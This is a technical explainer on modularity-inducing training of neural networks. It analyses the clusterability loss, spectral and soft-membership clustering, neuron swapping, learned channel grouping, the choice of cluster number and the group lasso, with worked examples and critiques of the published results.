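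### The clusterability loss

The loss treats one weight matrix W at a time. It divides the matrix's input neurons and output neurons into k equal clusters each, then pairs the first input cluster with the first output cluster, the second with the second, and so on. In one of Golechha and colleagues' networks, a matrix connects 64 neurons to 64 others. With k = 4, each cluster has 16 inputs and 16 outputs, so 1,024 of the 4,096 weights lie inside clusters and the other 3,072 cross between them.

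Let Iᵢⱼ be 1 if the weight Wᵢⱼ lies inside a cluster and 0 if it crosses. Then

C = Σ Iᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² ÷ Σ Wᵢⱼ²,

and training minimizes

task loss − λC.

Subtracting λC from the loss is the same as adding the penalty λ(1 − C), apart from a constant, and 1 − C is the share of squared weight that crosses between clusters. The paper uses a minus sign where it defines the loss and a plus sign where it describes the training procedure. The plus sign is correct only if the term after it falls as clustering improves, as 1 − C does. Adding λC would train the network to move weight out of its clusters.

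The first published form of the loss had another problem. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) defined the score with the weights themselves instead of their squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel. If the two light weights in the four-neuron network were 1 and −1, they would add up to 0, and the network would get a perfect score of 1 with both links still in place. The preprint reports a score of 0.99 for small image classifiers that performed about as well as the originals, but under the printed formula this number doesn't show that the cross-cluster weights were small. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the preprint in July 2025, some months after the longer study appeared.

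### How the gradient changes the weights

Write ‖W‖² for the sum of all the squared weights. Changing Wᵢⱼ changes the numerator of C at the rate 2WᵢⱼIᵢⱼ and the denominator at the rate 2Wᵢⱼ. The quotient rule then gives

∂C/∂Wᵢⱼ = 2Wᵢⱼ(Iᵢⱼ − C) / ‖W‖².

For a cross-cluster weight, the bracket is −C, so each training step shrinks the weight towards zero by an amount proportional to its size. For a weight inside a cluster, the bracket is 1 − C, so the weight grows in magnitude.

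In the four-neuron network, ‖W‖² is 20 and C is 0.9. The gradient is 2 × 3 × 0.1/20 = +0.03 for the heavy weights and 2 × 1 × (−0.9)/20 = −0.09 for the light ones. A step of size 1 would change the 3s to 3.03 and the 1s to 0.91, raising C to about 0.917.

The balance between the two effects shifts during training. With four clusters and random weights, C starts near 0.25, and inside weights grow by three times the percentage that cross-cluster weights shrink. As C approaches 1, the push on the inside weights fades and nearly all the remaining change is in the cross-cluster weights. Throughout training, to a first approximation, a step on C leaves ‖W‖² unchanged and only moves squared weight from outside the clusters to inside. Like the n-cut, C stays the same if all the weights in the matrix shrink in proportion.

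When plain gradient descent takes small steps on the penalty alone, C/(1 − C) grows by the same factor at every step, about 1.2 in the example. C therefore rises quickly through the middle of its range and slowly near 1. It never reaches 1, because a weight that shrinks by a percentage of itself never becomes exactly zero.

Golechha and colleagues train their image classifiers with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Where the penalty outweighs the task loss, Adam therefore shrinks a small cross-cluster weight about as fast as a large one, so small weights get close to zero much sooner than under plain gradient descent.

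### Cost per step

Computing C takes one pass over the matrix, squaring each weight and adding it to one or both totals. For an n × n matrix, this takes time proportional to n² and a constant amount of extra memory. With a batch of 64 images, the penalty adds perhaps one or two percent to the computation in a training step, because the forward pass already uses every weight 64 times and the backward pass uses it about twice as often.

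Golechha and colleagues' MNIST network has 922 neurons, counting pixels and outputs, and about 55,000 weights. A full eigenvalue computation on its weight graph would take roughly 922³, or nearly 800 million, operations per step. An iterative method that finds only a few eigenvectors is a fairer comparison. Each iteration makes one pass over the links, so computing C takes about as much work as one iteration, and the method usually needs many. C also has a well-defined gradient for every matrix that isn't entirely zero, so it avoids the problem with tied eigenvalues.

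C takes little compute to calculate because it only measures a given division and doesn't involve finding a good one, which is the hardest part of the problem. Fixing the division also has the advantage that a network can't raise C by separating its early layers from its late ones, because each cluster contains both inputs and outputs of the same matrix.

### Why not modularity Q?

Golechha and colleagues give three reasons for using C instead of Newman's Q. They write that Q assumes a link is either present or absent, while network weights vary continuously. They also want large weights to count disproportionately, and a formula whose terms can't cancel when some weights are negative.

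The first reason is weak, because Q has a standard extension to links of different strengths. *Weighted network estimation by the use of topological graph metrics* (Spyrou and Escudero, 2017) works out the derivative of Q for weighted graphs. It uses such derivatives to adjust link strengths by gradient descent until a network has the desired properties, which is close to what a clustering penalty does. The other two reasons support squaring the weights, but one can compute Q from squared weights too.

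If the squared weights serve as link strengths and all k clusters have the same volume, the two measures differ only by a constant:

Q = C − 1/k.

For the four-neuron network this gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. (The earlier value of 0.25 used unsquared weights.) The gradients are then identical too, so a step on Q would change the weights the same way as a step on C.

The two measures differ when the clusters become unequal. Q subtracts the square of each cluster's share of the volume, which favours clusters of similar volume. C has no such term, so it is simpler and easier to interpret, but it does not guard against weight collecting in one block as Q does. If all the weight in a matrix moved into one of its four blocks, C would be 1 and Q would be 0.

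### The training recipe

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the task loss alone for t steps.
2. Choose the matrices to cluster, and divide the inputs and outputs of each into k clusters.
3. Compute C for each of these matrices and add all the scores to the loss, with weight λ and the sign that rewards clustering.
4. Train on the combined loss for the remaining steps.

The first step was meant to let useful connections form before the penalty interfered with them, but it made no difference, so most of the published results use t = 0. For the second step, Golechha and colleagues form each cluster from neurons that the computer stores next to each other, because clusters chosen with more care gave no lasting advantage.

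They applied the recipe to several kinds of network, with k = 4 in the main experiments:

| Task | Network |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MLP with two hidden layers of 64 neurons |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | One convolutional layer with 16 channels, then two fully connected layers of 64 neurons |
| Addition modulo 113 | One-layer transformer of width 128 with four attention heads |
| Wikipedia text | GPT-2 small and other pretrained language models, fine-tuned with the penalty |

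The two image classifiers have no biases, and C does not include biases. In the language models, the penalty applies to the matrices that lead into and out of each layer's MLP.

The paper also gives inconsistent values for the penalty strength, with λ = 40 in the text and 20 in the table of settings. The discrepancy may not matter much, because Golechha and colleagues say that their results were stable across various values of λ. A rough calculation suggests why. With four clusters, moving from random weights to full separation raises C by about 0.75, which lowers the loss per matrix by 30 if λ is 40 and by 15 if it is 20. The task loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which is only about 2.3 for a ten-class classifier that guesses at random. Clustering is therefore by far the larger term at the start of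 training with either value of λ, so stability between the two is little evidence of what a much weaker penalty would do.

The same λ can also have different effects on different matrices. The penalty's gradient has a factor of 1/‖W‖², so under plain gradient descent, the penalty changes a matrix with ten times the total squared weight by a tenth of the percentage at each step. Adam partly compensates for this.

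### How much separation the loss achieves

The most detailed figures are for Pythia-70m, the small language model whose weights were hardly clustered after ordinary training. Fine-tuning it with the penalty for two epochs raised C to about 0.95 or more for every number of clusters that Golechha and colleagues tried. The last two columns of the table are estimates derived from their scores.

| k | C by chance | C before | C after | Typical cross-cluster weight, relative to an inside weight | Share of absolute weight still crossing |
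|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 11% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 10% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 9% | 39% |

The estimates assume that weight sizes have the same shape of distribution inside and outside the clusters. With four clusters, three quarters of the weights cross between clusters, but they make up only 3.4% of the total squared weight. The average squared cross-cluster weight is therefore about 1/85 of the average squared inside weight, so a typical cross-cluster weight is about a ninth the size of an inside one. Because there are three times as many cross-cluster weights, they still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

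A typical weight between clusters is 13% as large as one inside a cluster when there are two clusters, and 9% as large when there are eight. C still falls slightly as the number of clusters, k, rises, because a larger share of the weights crosses between clusters.

Whether 3.4% or 25% better describes the remaining interaction depends on how the contributions to a neuron combine. If they vary independently and by similar amounts, their variances add, so 3.4% of the variation in a neuron's input comes from other clusters and squared weight is the right measure. If many small contributions rise and fall together, they add directly, and the share of absolute weight is a better measure. C is not comparable with the n-cuts in the earlier tables, which use absolute weights. In the four-neuron network, for example, C is 0.9, but only 75% of the absolute weight is inside the clusters.

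Golechha and colleagues' table for Pythia shows how far fine-tuning can separate the weights, but it omits language-modelling loss, so readers can't tell from it how much worse the model became at predicting text. For GPT-2 small, they looked for the maximum separation that leaves performance intact and found that this maximum varied from layer to layer.

Their experiment on modular addition tracks both clustering and performance. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. According to the settings table, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs were used for training. (The table also lists 200 epochs, although the plotted run continues to about 700.) By the end, the transformer solved the task completely for both training pairs and new ones, and C was close to 1 in every matrix. The strengths of the sine and cosine waves in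 its number representations looked much like those found earlier by other researchers in ordinary transformers trained on this task. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clustered network learned the same algorithm. The similarity makes this likely, but it covers only the representations, which are the first stage of the computation.

So a network trained with a strong penalty can still solve its task perfectly, at least when the task is small and has an exact answer. The outcome may differ on harder tasks. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) used the clusterability loss as a baseline for their own method. They trained networks with fully connected layers of 512 neurons on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They report that the loss concentrates weights inside the preset groups but reduces accuracy.

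### Starting from clustered weights

Fixed clusters can also influence training without any penalty. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of c tags before training. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

After that they trained the network in the usual way. For their MLPs they used c = 10 and β = 0.6, so they multiplied weights within a tag by 4.6 and weights between tags by 0.6. About a tenth of the weights join neurons with the same tag, and 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the average absolute weight in a layer doesn't change.

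Before training begins, 54% of the absolute weight between hidden layers crosses from one tag to another. But C for the ten tags is already about 0.87, because it uses squared weights, and squaring exaggerates the difference between 4.6 and 0.6.

The table compares networks trained from ordinary and clustered initializations. Filan and colleagues computed the n-cuts using 12 clusters found by spectral clustering rather than the original tags, and averaged them over five networks.

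| Network | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, clustered start | Shuffled copies, clustered start | Test accuracy, ordinary and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 98.0%, 97.9% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.4%, 98.3% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.4%, 89.3% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 99.2%, 99.1% |
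| Convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 99.3%, 99.3% |

For the pruned MLPs on MNIST, the chance that a link starting in a cluster leads out of it fell from 74% to 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Pruning helps because it deletes the smallest weights. Weights between neurons with different tags start out almost eight times smaller than weights between neurons with the same tag, so many of them probably never grow large enough to avoid being pruned.

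The clustered start apparently achieved more than the eigenvalue penalty, although it takes only a single multiplication before training and the penalty takes an eigenvalue computation at every step. In Filan and colleagues' other experiment, the penalized and pruned networks had an n-cut of 5.51, similar to that of the networks with the clustered start. But this was only 0.80 below the n-cut of their shuffled copies, compared with a gap of 3.45 for the clustered start. The penalized networks had also lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison isn't controlled, because the penalized networks were much smaller and had less spare capacity.

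The task loss evidently did little to undo the initial clusters. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' observation that the loss doesn't distinguish modular solutions from the far more numerous mixed ones. A network that starts near a modular solution can stay near it, but nothing keeps shrinking the cross-cluster weights, and about half of the link ends still lead out of their clusters.

Convolutional networks responded much less. Before pruning, the networks with a clustered start had slightly lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, but after pruning they were less clustered than the copies. In VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, no network was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, pruned or not.

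The architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because Filan and colleagues initialized all their convolutional networks with a weaker bias toward weights within tags. With β = 0.8, initial weights within a tag were only 3.5 times as large as those between tags, compared with 7.7 times in the MLPs, and the share of absolute weight within tags was 28% instead of 46%. They report no convolutional results for β = 0.6, so it is unclear from their experiments how much of the difference a stronger initial bias would remove.

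## Choosing or learning which neurons belong together

Golechha and colleagues divide each layer into clusters before training and never change the division. One could instead compute the clusters from the weights after some training, keep adjusting them as training continues, or learn them by gradient descent together with the weights. All three methods let the clusters reflect what the network has learned, but they take extra computation and can fail in ways that a fixed assignment can't.

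### When arbitrary clusters are good enough

Reordering the hidden neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that it doesn't change the values of the most popular regularizers either.

Before training, each layer's weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so no hidden neuron differs systematically from the others. Putting neurons 1 to 16 in the first cluster is therefore as good as choosing any other 16, because reordering the initial weights gives an equally likely starting point. This is why Golechha and colleagues can use contiguous blocks of neurons "without loss of generality". The simplest version of Rossigneux and Haroun's method also uses contiguous blocks of equal width, but it leaves the weights unconstrained and activates only one block per layer for each input.

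The argument fails for pretrained networks, whose neurons already do different things. Suppose the four-neuron network is pretrained, with two weights of 3 and two of 1. C starts at 0.9 if the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, but at 0.1 if they are {a, d} and {b, c}. In the second case, the penalty shrinks the heavy weights and enlarges the light ones until the light ones become the heavier pair. Golechha and colleagues appear to use contiguous blocks for pretrained language models too. Fine-tuning still separated the clusters in Pythia-70m, but it may have destroyed structure that a better assignment would have preserved.

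Inputs and outputs aren't interchangeable either, because each has a fixed meaning. One of Liu and colleagues' test problems has four inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³.

Two separate parts can solve this problem, one with x₂ and x₄ and the other with x₁ and x₃. If someone instead assigns x₁ and x₂ to one cluster and x₃ and x₄ to the other, each output needs an input from the wrong cluster, however the hidden neurons are arranged. Similarly, dividing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into four contiguous blocks would give each cluster a band of seven rows, and ten digit classes don't divide equally among four clusters. (SplitNet, a method covered in the next section, learns which classes to group.)

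Relabelling neurons doesn't change the size of the clusters. If a layer has four clusters of 16 neurons, no relabelling can fit a part of the network that needs 30 neurons into one cluster.

### Computing clusters from a partly trained network

Golechha and colleagues compute clusters with bipartite spectral clustering. A graph is bipartite if its points fall into two sets and every link runs from one set to the other, like the inputs and outputs of a single weight matrix. The algorithm takes a matrix A of link strengths, with a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron, and has three steps:

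1. Normalize the matrix. Divide each entry by the square root of its row's sum and by the square root of its column's sum, so that neurons with many strong links don't dominate.
2. Compute a singular value decomposition, which writes the normalized matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of one number per input, one number per output and a singular value that measures its strength. Keep the k strongest patterns.
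3. Use the k numbers for each neuron as its coordinates, and run k-means on the inputs and again on the outputs.

In the four-neuron network, every row and column sums to 4, so step 1 turns the 3s into 0.75 and the 1s into 0.25. The singular values are 1 and 0.5. In the first pattern, all neurons get the same number. In the second, a and c get +0.71, while b and d get −0.71. With k = 2, k-means therefore groups a with c and b with d. This is ordinary spectral clustering in another form, because each singular value σ corresponds to the eigenvalue 1 − σ of the normalized Laplacian, here 0 and 0.5.

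Because k-means runs separately on the two sides, nothing ensures that input cluster 1 belongs with output cluster 1. If the algorithm pairs a with d and b with c, C is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The published pseudocode has no step for matching the clusters. Running k-means once on all the neurons together would solve the problem, or the code could try the possible pairings and keep the one with the highest C. If Golechha and colleagues' code also lacks a matching step, poor matching may partly explain why some of their scores for ordinary networks are close to chance.

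The matrix A can be computed from the weights or from their gradients during training. The gradient version is based on the idea that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit. Golechha and colleagues set A to the "average cosine similarity of the gradients", but don't explain which gradients they compare to compute each weight's entry. On CIFAR-10, gradients gave somewhat better clusters than weights did, but the clusters were still not far above chance.

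In the 2024 version of their study, Golechha and colleagues trained small image classifiers for one epoch, clustered a layer by its weights, and trained for ten more epochs with the penalty. This procedure produced their unreliable score of 0.99. By 2025 they had dropped the clustering step. Gradient-based clusters gave a slightly higher C at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

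This is unsurprising, since plain gradient descent on the penalty multiplies C/(1 − C) by the same factor at every step. Raising C from 0.25 to 0.99 multiplies this ratio by 297, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.30 multiplies the ratio by only 1.29, so starting at 0.30 saves about 4% of the steps. Golechha and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and don't say whether better starting clusters preserved more accuracy. They might in a pretrained model, since the penalty would have less existing structure to undo.

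### Swapping neurons during training

An eigenvalue penalty effectively recomputes the clusters at every step. Liu and colleagues do something cheaper in their method, brain-inspired modular training. They give each neuron a position, with the neurons of a layer evenly spaced along a line, and add a penalty equal to

λ × Σ (length of the link × absolute weight).

The penalty is larger for long links than for short ones, so placing neurons that work together near each other lowers it. Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long link but can't move the neurons it connects, and it sometimes gets stuck with long links still in place. So every 200 steps, the algorithm picks the neurons in each layer with the largest total weight. It swaps each of them with whichever neuron in the same layer lowers the penalty most, if any swap lowers it. The weights move with the neurons, so the network's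 outputs don't change.

Testing every order is impossible, since even 64 neurons can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Liu and colleagues say a round of swaps takes computation on the order of nqL, where n is the number of neurons per layer, q is the number selected in each layer, and L is the number of layers. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons and q = 30, this means 3,840 candidate swaps per round, or an average of about 19 per training step.

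Inputs and outputs can also swap places. On the problem with four inputs and two outputs, the network split into the two correct parts, and its loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other formulas, the loss rose about eightfold and elevenfold, but it started very small and stayed below 0.002. Soligo and colleagues applied the method to agents that move through a three-dimensional grid. The inputs for an object's position along each axis ended up beside the actions that move the agent along that axis. Neither the distance penalty nor the swapping alone produced networks as modular as the two did together.

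Liu and colleagues' penalty depends on distance and doesn't define clusters, so someone has to find them afterwards. Swapping neurons would also work with preset clusters and the score C. In the badly assigned four-neuron network, swapping c and d raises C from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing any weight. Golechha and colleagues mention swapping and the computation it requires, but don't try it with their loss. A round of swaps before fine-tuning seems an obvious test for pretrained models.

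### Soft memberships

Gradient descent can't learn an all-or-nothing assignment directly, because a neuron can't move slightly from one cluster to another. The usual solution is soft memberships, like those in the n-cut losses described earlier. Each neuron gets k adjustable scores, one per cluster, which the softmax function turns into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares form a matrix S with a row for each neuron and a column for each cluster.

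Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2019), in *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*, train such a matrix with a relaxed version of the n-cut. Their method, MinCutPool, groups the points of graphs that serve as data, such as molecules. It first rescales each link by the degrees of its two ends. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the loss for unscaled links:

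−Tr(SᵀAS) / Tr(SᵀDS) + ‖SᵀS/‖SᵀS‖ − I/√k‖.

A again holds the link strengths between all pairs of points, D is the degree matrix, Tr is the trace, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If every neuron belongs entirely to one cluster, the first fraction is the share of link ends that stay within their cluster. This share is highest when all neurons join the same cluster, so the formula needs the second term, which is zero only when the clusters are equal in size and don't overlap.

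Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, use modularity instead. The loss of their method, Deep Modularity Networks or DMoN, is

−Tr(SᵀBS)/2m + (√k/n) × ‖cluster sizes‖ − 1,

where m is the total link weight, n is the number of points, and B is A minus the link strengths expected by chance. The first term is −Q, computed from soft memberships. The cluster sizes are the column sums of S, and the part of the loss that contains them, including the −1, is called the collapse term. It is zero when the sizes are equal.

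The table applies both losses to the four-neuron network, where rescaling the links makes no difference.

| Memberships | MinCutPool: cut term | MinCutPool: balance term | Total | DMoN: modularity term | DMoN: collapse term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All in one cluster | −1 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
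| Every neuron half in each | −1 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cut term alone is lowest for the two useless solutions in the last rows, so the balance term is needed to rank the right division first. Modularity already ranks it first, but Tsitsulin and colleagues add the collapse term because they argue that gradient descent can still get trapped with everything in one cluster. They give the range of this term as 0 to 1, but by their formula it reaches √k − 1 when all points join one cluster. This is 1 for four clusters and about 2.5 for twelve, so the penalty for collapse grows with k.

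Researchers disagree about how well MinCutPool's balance term works. Bianchi and colleagues report that their method never produces degenerate clusters in practice. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that the balance term dominated training on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and that the cut term ended up worse than for random clusters. *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that the balance term fell while the cut term stayed flat. Sometimes the balance term did not fall either, and the clusters were degenerate.

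On Cora, DMoN reached a modularity of 0.765 and MinCutPool reached 0.703. A standard statistical model that used only the citation links, without a neural network, reached 0.773. Learned memberships are therefore not necessarily better than older methods at finding clusters in a fixed graph. They are attractive for clusterability training because they can change smoothly as the graph changes.

Both balance terms favour clusters of equal size but allow some deviation, so learning S with either one only partly removes the restriction to equal sizes. He et al. warn that a related balance term, which maximizes the entropy of the assignments, is misleading when the true clusters differ in size.

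### Training weights and assignments together

Nobody appears to have trained a network's weights together with a matrix S that minimizes a cut or modularity loss on those same weights. The closest published methods learn connections and weights together, but they use only the task loss.

Wang, Kan and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Learnable Group Convolution for Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method intended to speed up image classifiers by learning how to group channels. A group convolution divides a layer's channels into groups and has no weights between groups, so it is a block-diagonal layer. The method gives each input and output channel a score for every group and uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares. It then assigns the channel to the group with the largest share and removes all weights between groups. The gradient reaches the scores through the softmax.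 With four groups, the same ImageNet network had an error rate of 29.0% with fixed groups and 25.3% with learned ones. The error rate was 26.2% when the network learned only which inputs each group used.

This is a large benefit, but part of it may not carry over to clusterability training. Each layer learns its own groups, so a channel can move to a different group in the next layer. This lets information mix between groups, which probably helps accuracy but prevents the groups from forming separate parts that run through several layers.

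*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) instead gives each neuron a learned position in three-dimensional space and links neurons in adjacent layers only if they lie within a fixed radius of each other. The gradient pulls two linked neurons closer together when a stronger link would reduce the task loss, and pushes them apart when a weaker one would. Zhou and colleagues tested small networks on artificial functions and measured the area under the curve of test error against training-set size. On functions made of independent modules, this area was 56% smaller than for an ordinary dense network, but the dense network did better on a function that combined many inputs at once.

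Freezing the positions, or replacing them with a fixed random pattern of links, made the results worse on functions composed of simpler ones. This doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, because inputs also have positions and aren't interchangeable, so a fixed pattern limits which inputs can combine. A weakness of learned positions is that two neurons that drift farther apart than the radius lose their link and get no direct gradient to restore it, so only their other links can bring them back together.

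A combined method could minimize the task loss plus λ times a MinCutPool or DMoN loss computed from the current weights. With four clusters, this would add 3,688 scores to the about 55,000 weights in Golechha and colleagues' MNIST classifier. Bianchi and colleagues' complexity formula gives roughly 230,000 operations per step for the clustering loss, far fewer than one pass of a batch of 64 images through the network.

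The difficulty is more likely to be in the training. If the network can learn which neurons belong to which cluster, it can get a perfect score on C by putting them all in one cluster, which it can't do when the clusters are fixed. Even with a balance term, it could put the early layers in one cluster and the late layers in another. Balancing the clusters within each layer would prevent this.

Chance links between neurons early in training can also become permanent. If two neurons happen to have a strong link, the loss moves them into the same cluster, and the penalty then strengthens their link further. One possible remedy is the term that *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025) adds to DMoN to keep memberships undecided for longer. Another is to train in two stages. *Beyond the Academic Monoculture* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of graph clustering,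 describes hybrid methods that first learn a representation of the data and then train it together with the clusters. For a weight graph, the equivalent would be to train the network normally, compute good clusters, and then let the weights and memberships change together.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Most of these methods require someone to choose the number of clusters, k. Golechha and colleagues say they chose four arbitrarily, and they recommend considering the task and perhaps trying several values.

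Researchers can't use C to choose the number of clusters, k, because a single cluster always scores 1. Subtracting the chance level, 1/k, from C gives the modularity Q if the clusters have equal volume. For the fine-tuned Pythia-70m, the result is 0.48 with two clusters, 0.72 with four and 0.82 with eight, so it is highest for the largest number tested. Such measures can help find the number of clusters in an existing graph, but here the penalty created the clusters, and the weights adapted to whatever k the researchers chose.

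It makes more sense to see how performance changes with k. Wang and colleagues did so for a small image classifier, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10:

| Groups | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.89% | 1.18 million |
| 3 | 5.80% | 0.85 million |
| 4 | 5.84% | 0.68 million |
| 5 | 6.12% | 0.58 million |
| 6 | 6.33% | 0.51 million |
| 7 | 6.34% | 0.46 million |
| 8 | 6.91% | 0.43 million |

Using up to four groups did not measurably increase the error, but using more did. The error rose faster with fixed groups, from 6.04% with two groups to 7.51% with eight. Adding groups increases the error partly because doubling the number of groups halves the total number of weights inside them.

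One can also estimate k from a network trained without the penalty, for example by looking for a gap between its small eigenvalues and the rest or by maximizing Q. Lange et al. maximized modularity on graphs of how similar neurons are, not on weight graphs, and found that stronger ordinary regularization made the clusters more distinct but left their number roughly constant. If this also holds for weight graphs, the estimate wouldn't depend much on how the first network was regularized. But ordinary networks are so weakly clustered that the estimate could still be unreliable.

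A network can also learn the number of groups. *Differentiable Learning-to-Group Channels via Groupable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) does this separately for each convolutional layer, and the number of extra parameters grows only logarithmically with the number of channels. MinCutPool and DMoN are less flexible because their balance terms penalize empty clusters, which pushes the network to use all k clusters.

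The number of clusters isn't always obvious from the task. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, it formed three parallel parts, although nothing in the problem obviously divides into three. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

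## Zeroing whole blocks of weights and splitting a network by class

The clusterability loss shrinks cross-cluster weights but never reduces them to zero. After Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m with four clusters, the weights between clusters made up roughly a quarter of the total absolute weight. The group lasso, an older penalty from statistics, can set a whole block of weights to exactly zero. Nothing then passes between the two clusters through that matrix, so an engineer can delete the block.

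### How the group lasso removes a block

The group lasso needs a list of groups of weights. In Golechha and colleagues' 64 × 64 matrix with four clusters, for example, the groups could be the 12 off-diagonal blocks of 256 weights each. Write ‖w‖ for the norm of a group, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The penalty is

λ Σ ‖w‖, summed over all groups.

The norm is not squared, and this is why groups can reach zero. Training alternates between two steps. An ordinary gradient step on the task loss gives a group some new value w. A shrinkage step then replaces w with the vector v that minimizes

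½‖v − w‖² + t‖v‖,

where t is the learning rate times λ. The first term keeps v close to w, and the second rewards a short v.

For any given length r of v, the first term is smallest when v points in the same direction as w, and it then equals ½(‖w‖ − r)². So only the length remains to be chosen, by minimizing

½(‖w‖ − r)² + tr, with r ≥ 0.

The derivative is r − ‖w‖ + t. It is zero at r = ‖w‖ − t, provided that this is positive. If ‖w‖ is t or less, the derivative is positive for every r above zero, so the minimum is at r = 0. The whole shrinkage step is therefore

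v = max(0, 1 − t/‖w‖) × w.

If a group's norm is above the threshold t, the norm shrinks by t; otherwise, every weight in the group becomes exactly zero.

With a squared penalty, ½t‖v‖², the same calculation gives r = ‖w‖/(1 + t). Each step removes a fixed percentage of the norm, so the group keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The table shows what each penalty does, with no task loss, to a 2 × 2 off-diagonal block with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, whose norm is 0.5. The group lasso's threshold is 0.2, and the squared penalty's strength is set so that both take an equally large first step.

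| Step | Group lasso: norm | Group lasso: weights | Squared penalty: norm | Squared penalty: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.12, 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.144, 0.072, 0.072, 0.036 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.108 | 0.086, 0.043, 0.043, 0.022 |
| 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 0.0024, 0.0012, 0.0012, 0.0006 |

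In real training, the task loss opposes the penalty. A block at zero stays there unless the gradient of the task loss with respect to the block has a norm above λ, so a connection between two clusters returns only if it lowers the task loss by more than λ per unit of the block's norm.

An L1 penalty also produces exact zeros, but it shrinks each weight separately. With a threshold of 0.1, it would set the smallest weight in the example to zero after one step, the two middle ones after two steps, and the largest after four. Two clusters stay connected as long as any weight between them is nonzero.

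The group lasso has the opposite weakness. Suppose a block of 256 weights contains one useful weight of 1 and 255 weights of 0.01. The block's norm is about 1.01, so a threshold of 0.1 shrinks every weight by roughly 10%, and the small ones go from 0.01 to 0.009. An L1 penalty with the same threshold would have set all 255 to zero. Under the group lasso, one large weight can keep the rest of its block from being zeroed, so the size of the groups matters a good deal.

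Plain gradient descent does not produce exact zeros even with the group lasso. The gradient of ‖w‖ has length 1 everywhere except at zero, so a small group overshoots zero by about the same distance at every step and jitters around it. Exact zeros require either the shrinkage step or a final cut that deletes everything close to zero.

### The ordering problem

Wen and colleagues introduced structured sparsity learning in 2016, applying the group lasso to convolutional networks to make them smaller and faster. Its groups are whole filters, channels or layers. These groups are easy to define because a filter or channel corresponds to a row or column of the weight matrix, and reordering the neurons doesn't change that.

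Which weights fall in the off-diagonal blocks depends on the order of the neurons. For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs might connect odd inputs only to odd outputs and even inputs only to even outputs, with equally large weights on all these connections. The layer consists of two separate parts, and putting the neurons in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 makes its weight matrix block-diagonal. In the original order, however, the block from inputs 1 and 2 to outputs 3 and 4 contains two large weights, as many as each diagonal block. A group lasso on the off-diagonal blocks would therefore destroy the existing division.

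It doesn't matter which clusters untrained hidden neurons are assigned to, but it does matter how image classes are grouped. There are about 7 × 10⁵⁵ ways to divide 100 classes into four groups of 25, and most of them would separate classes that rely on the same features.

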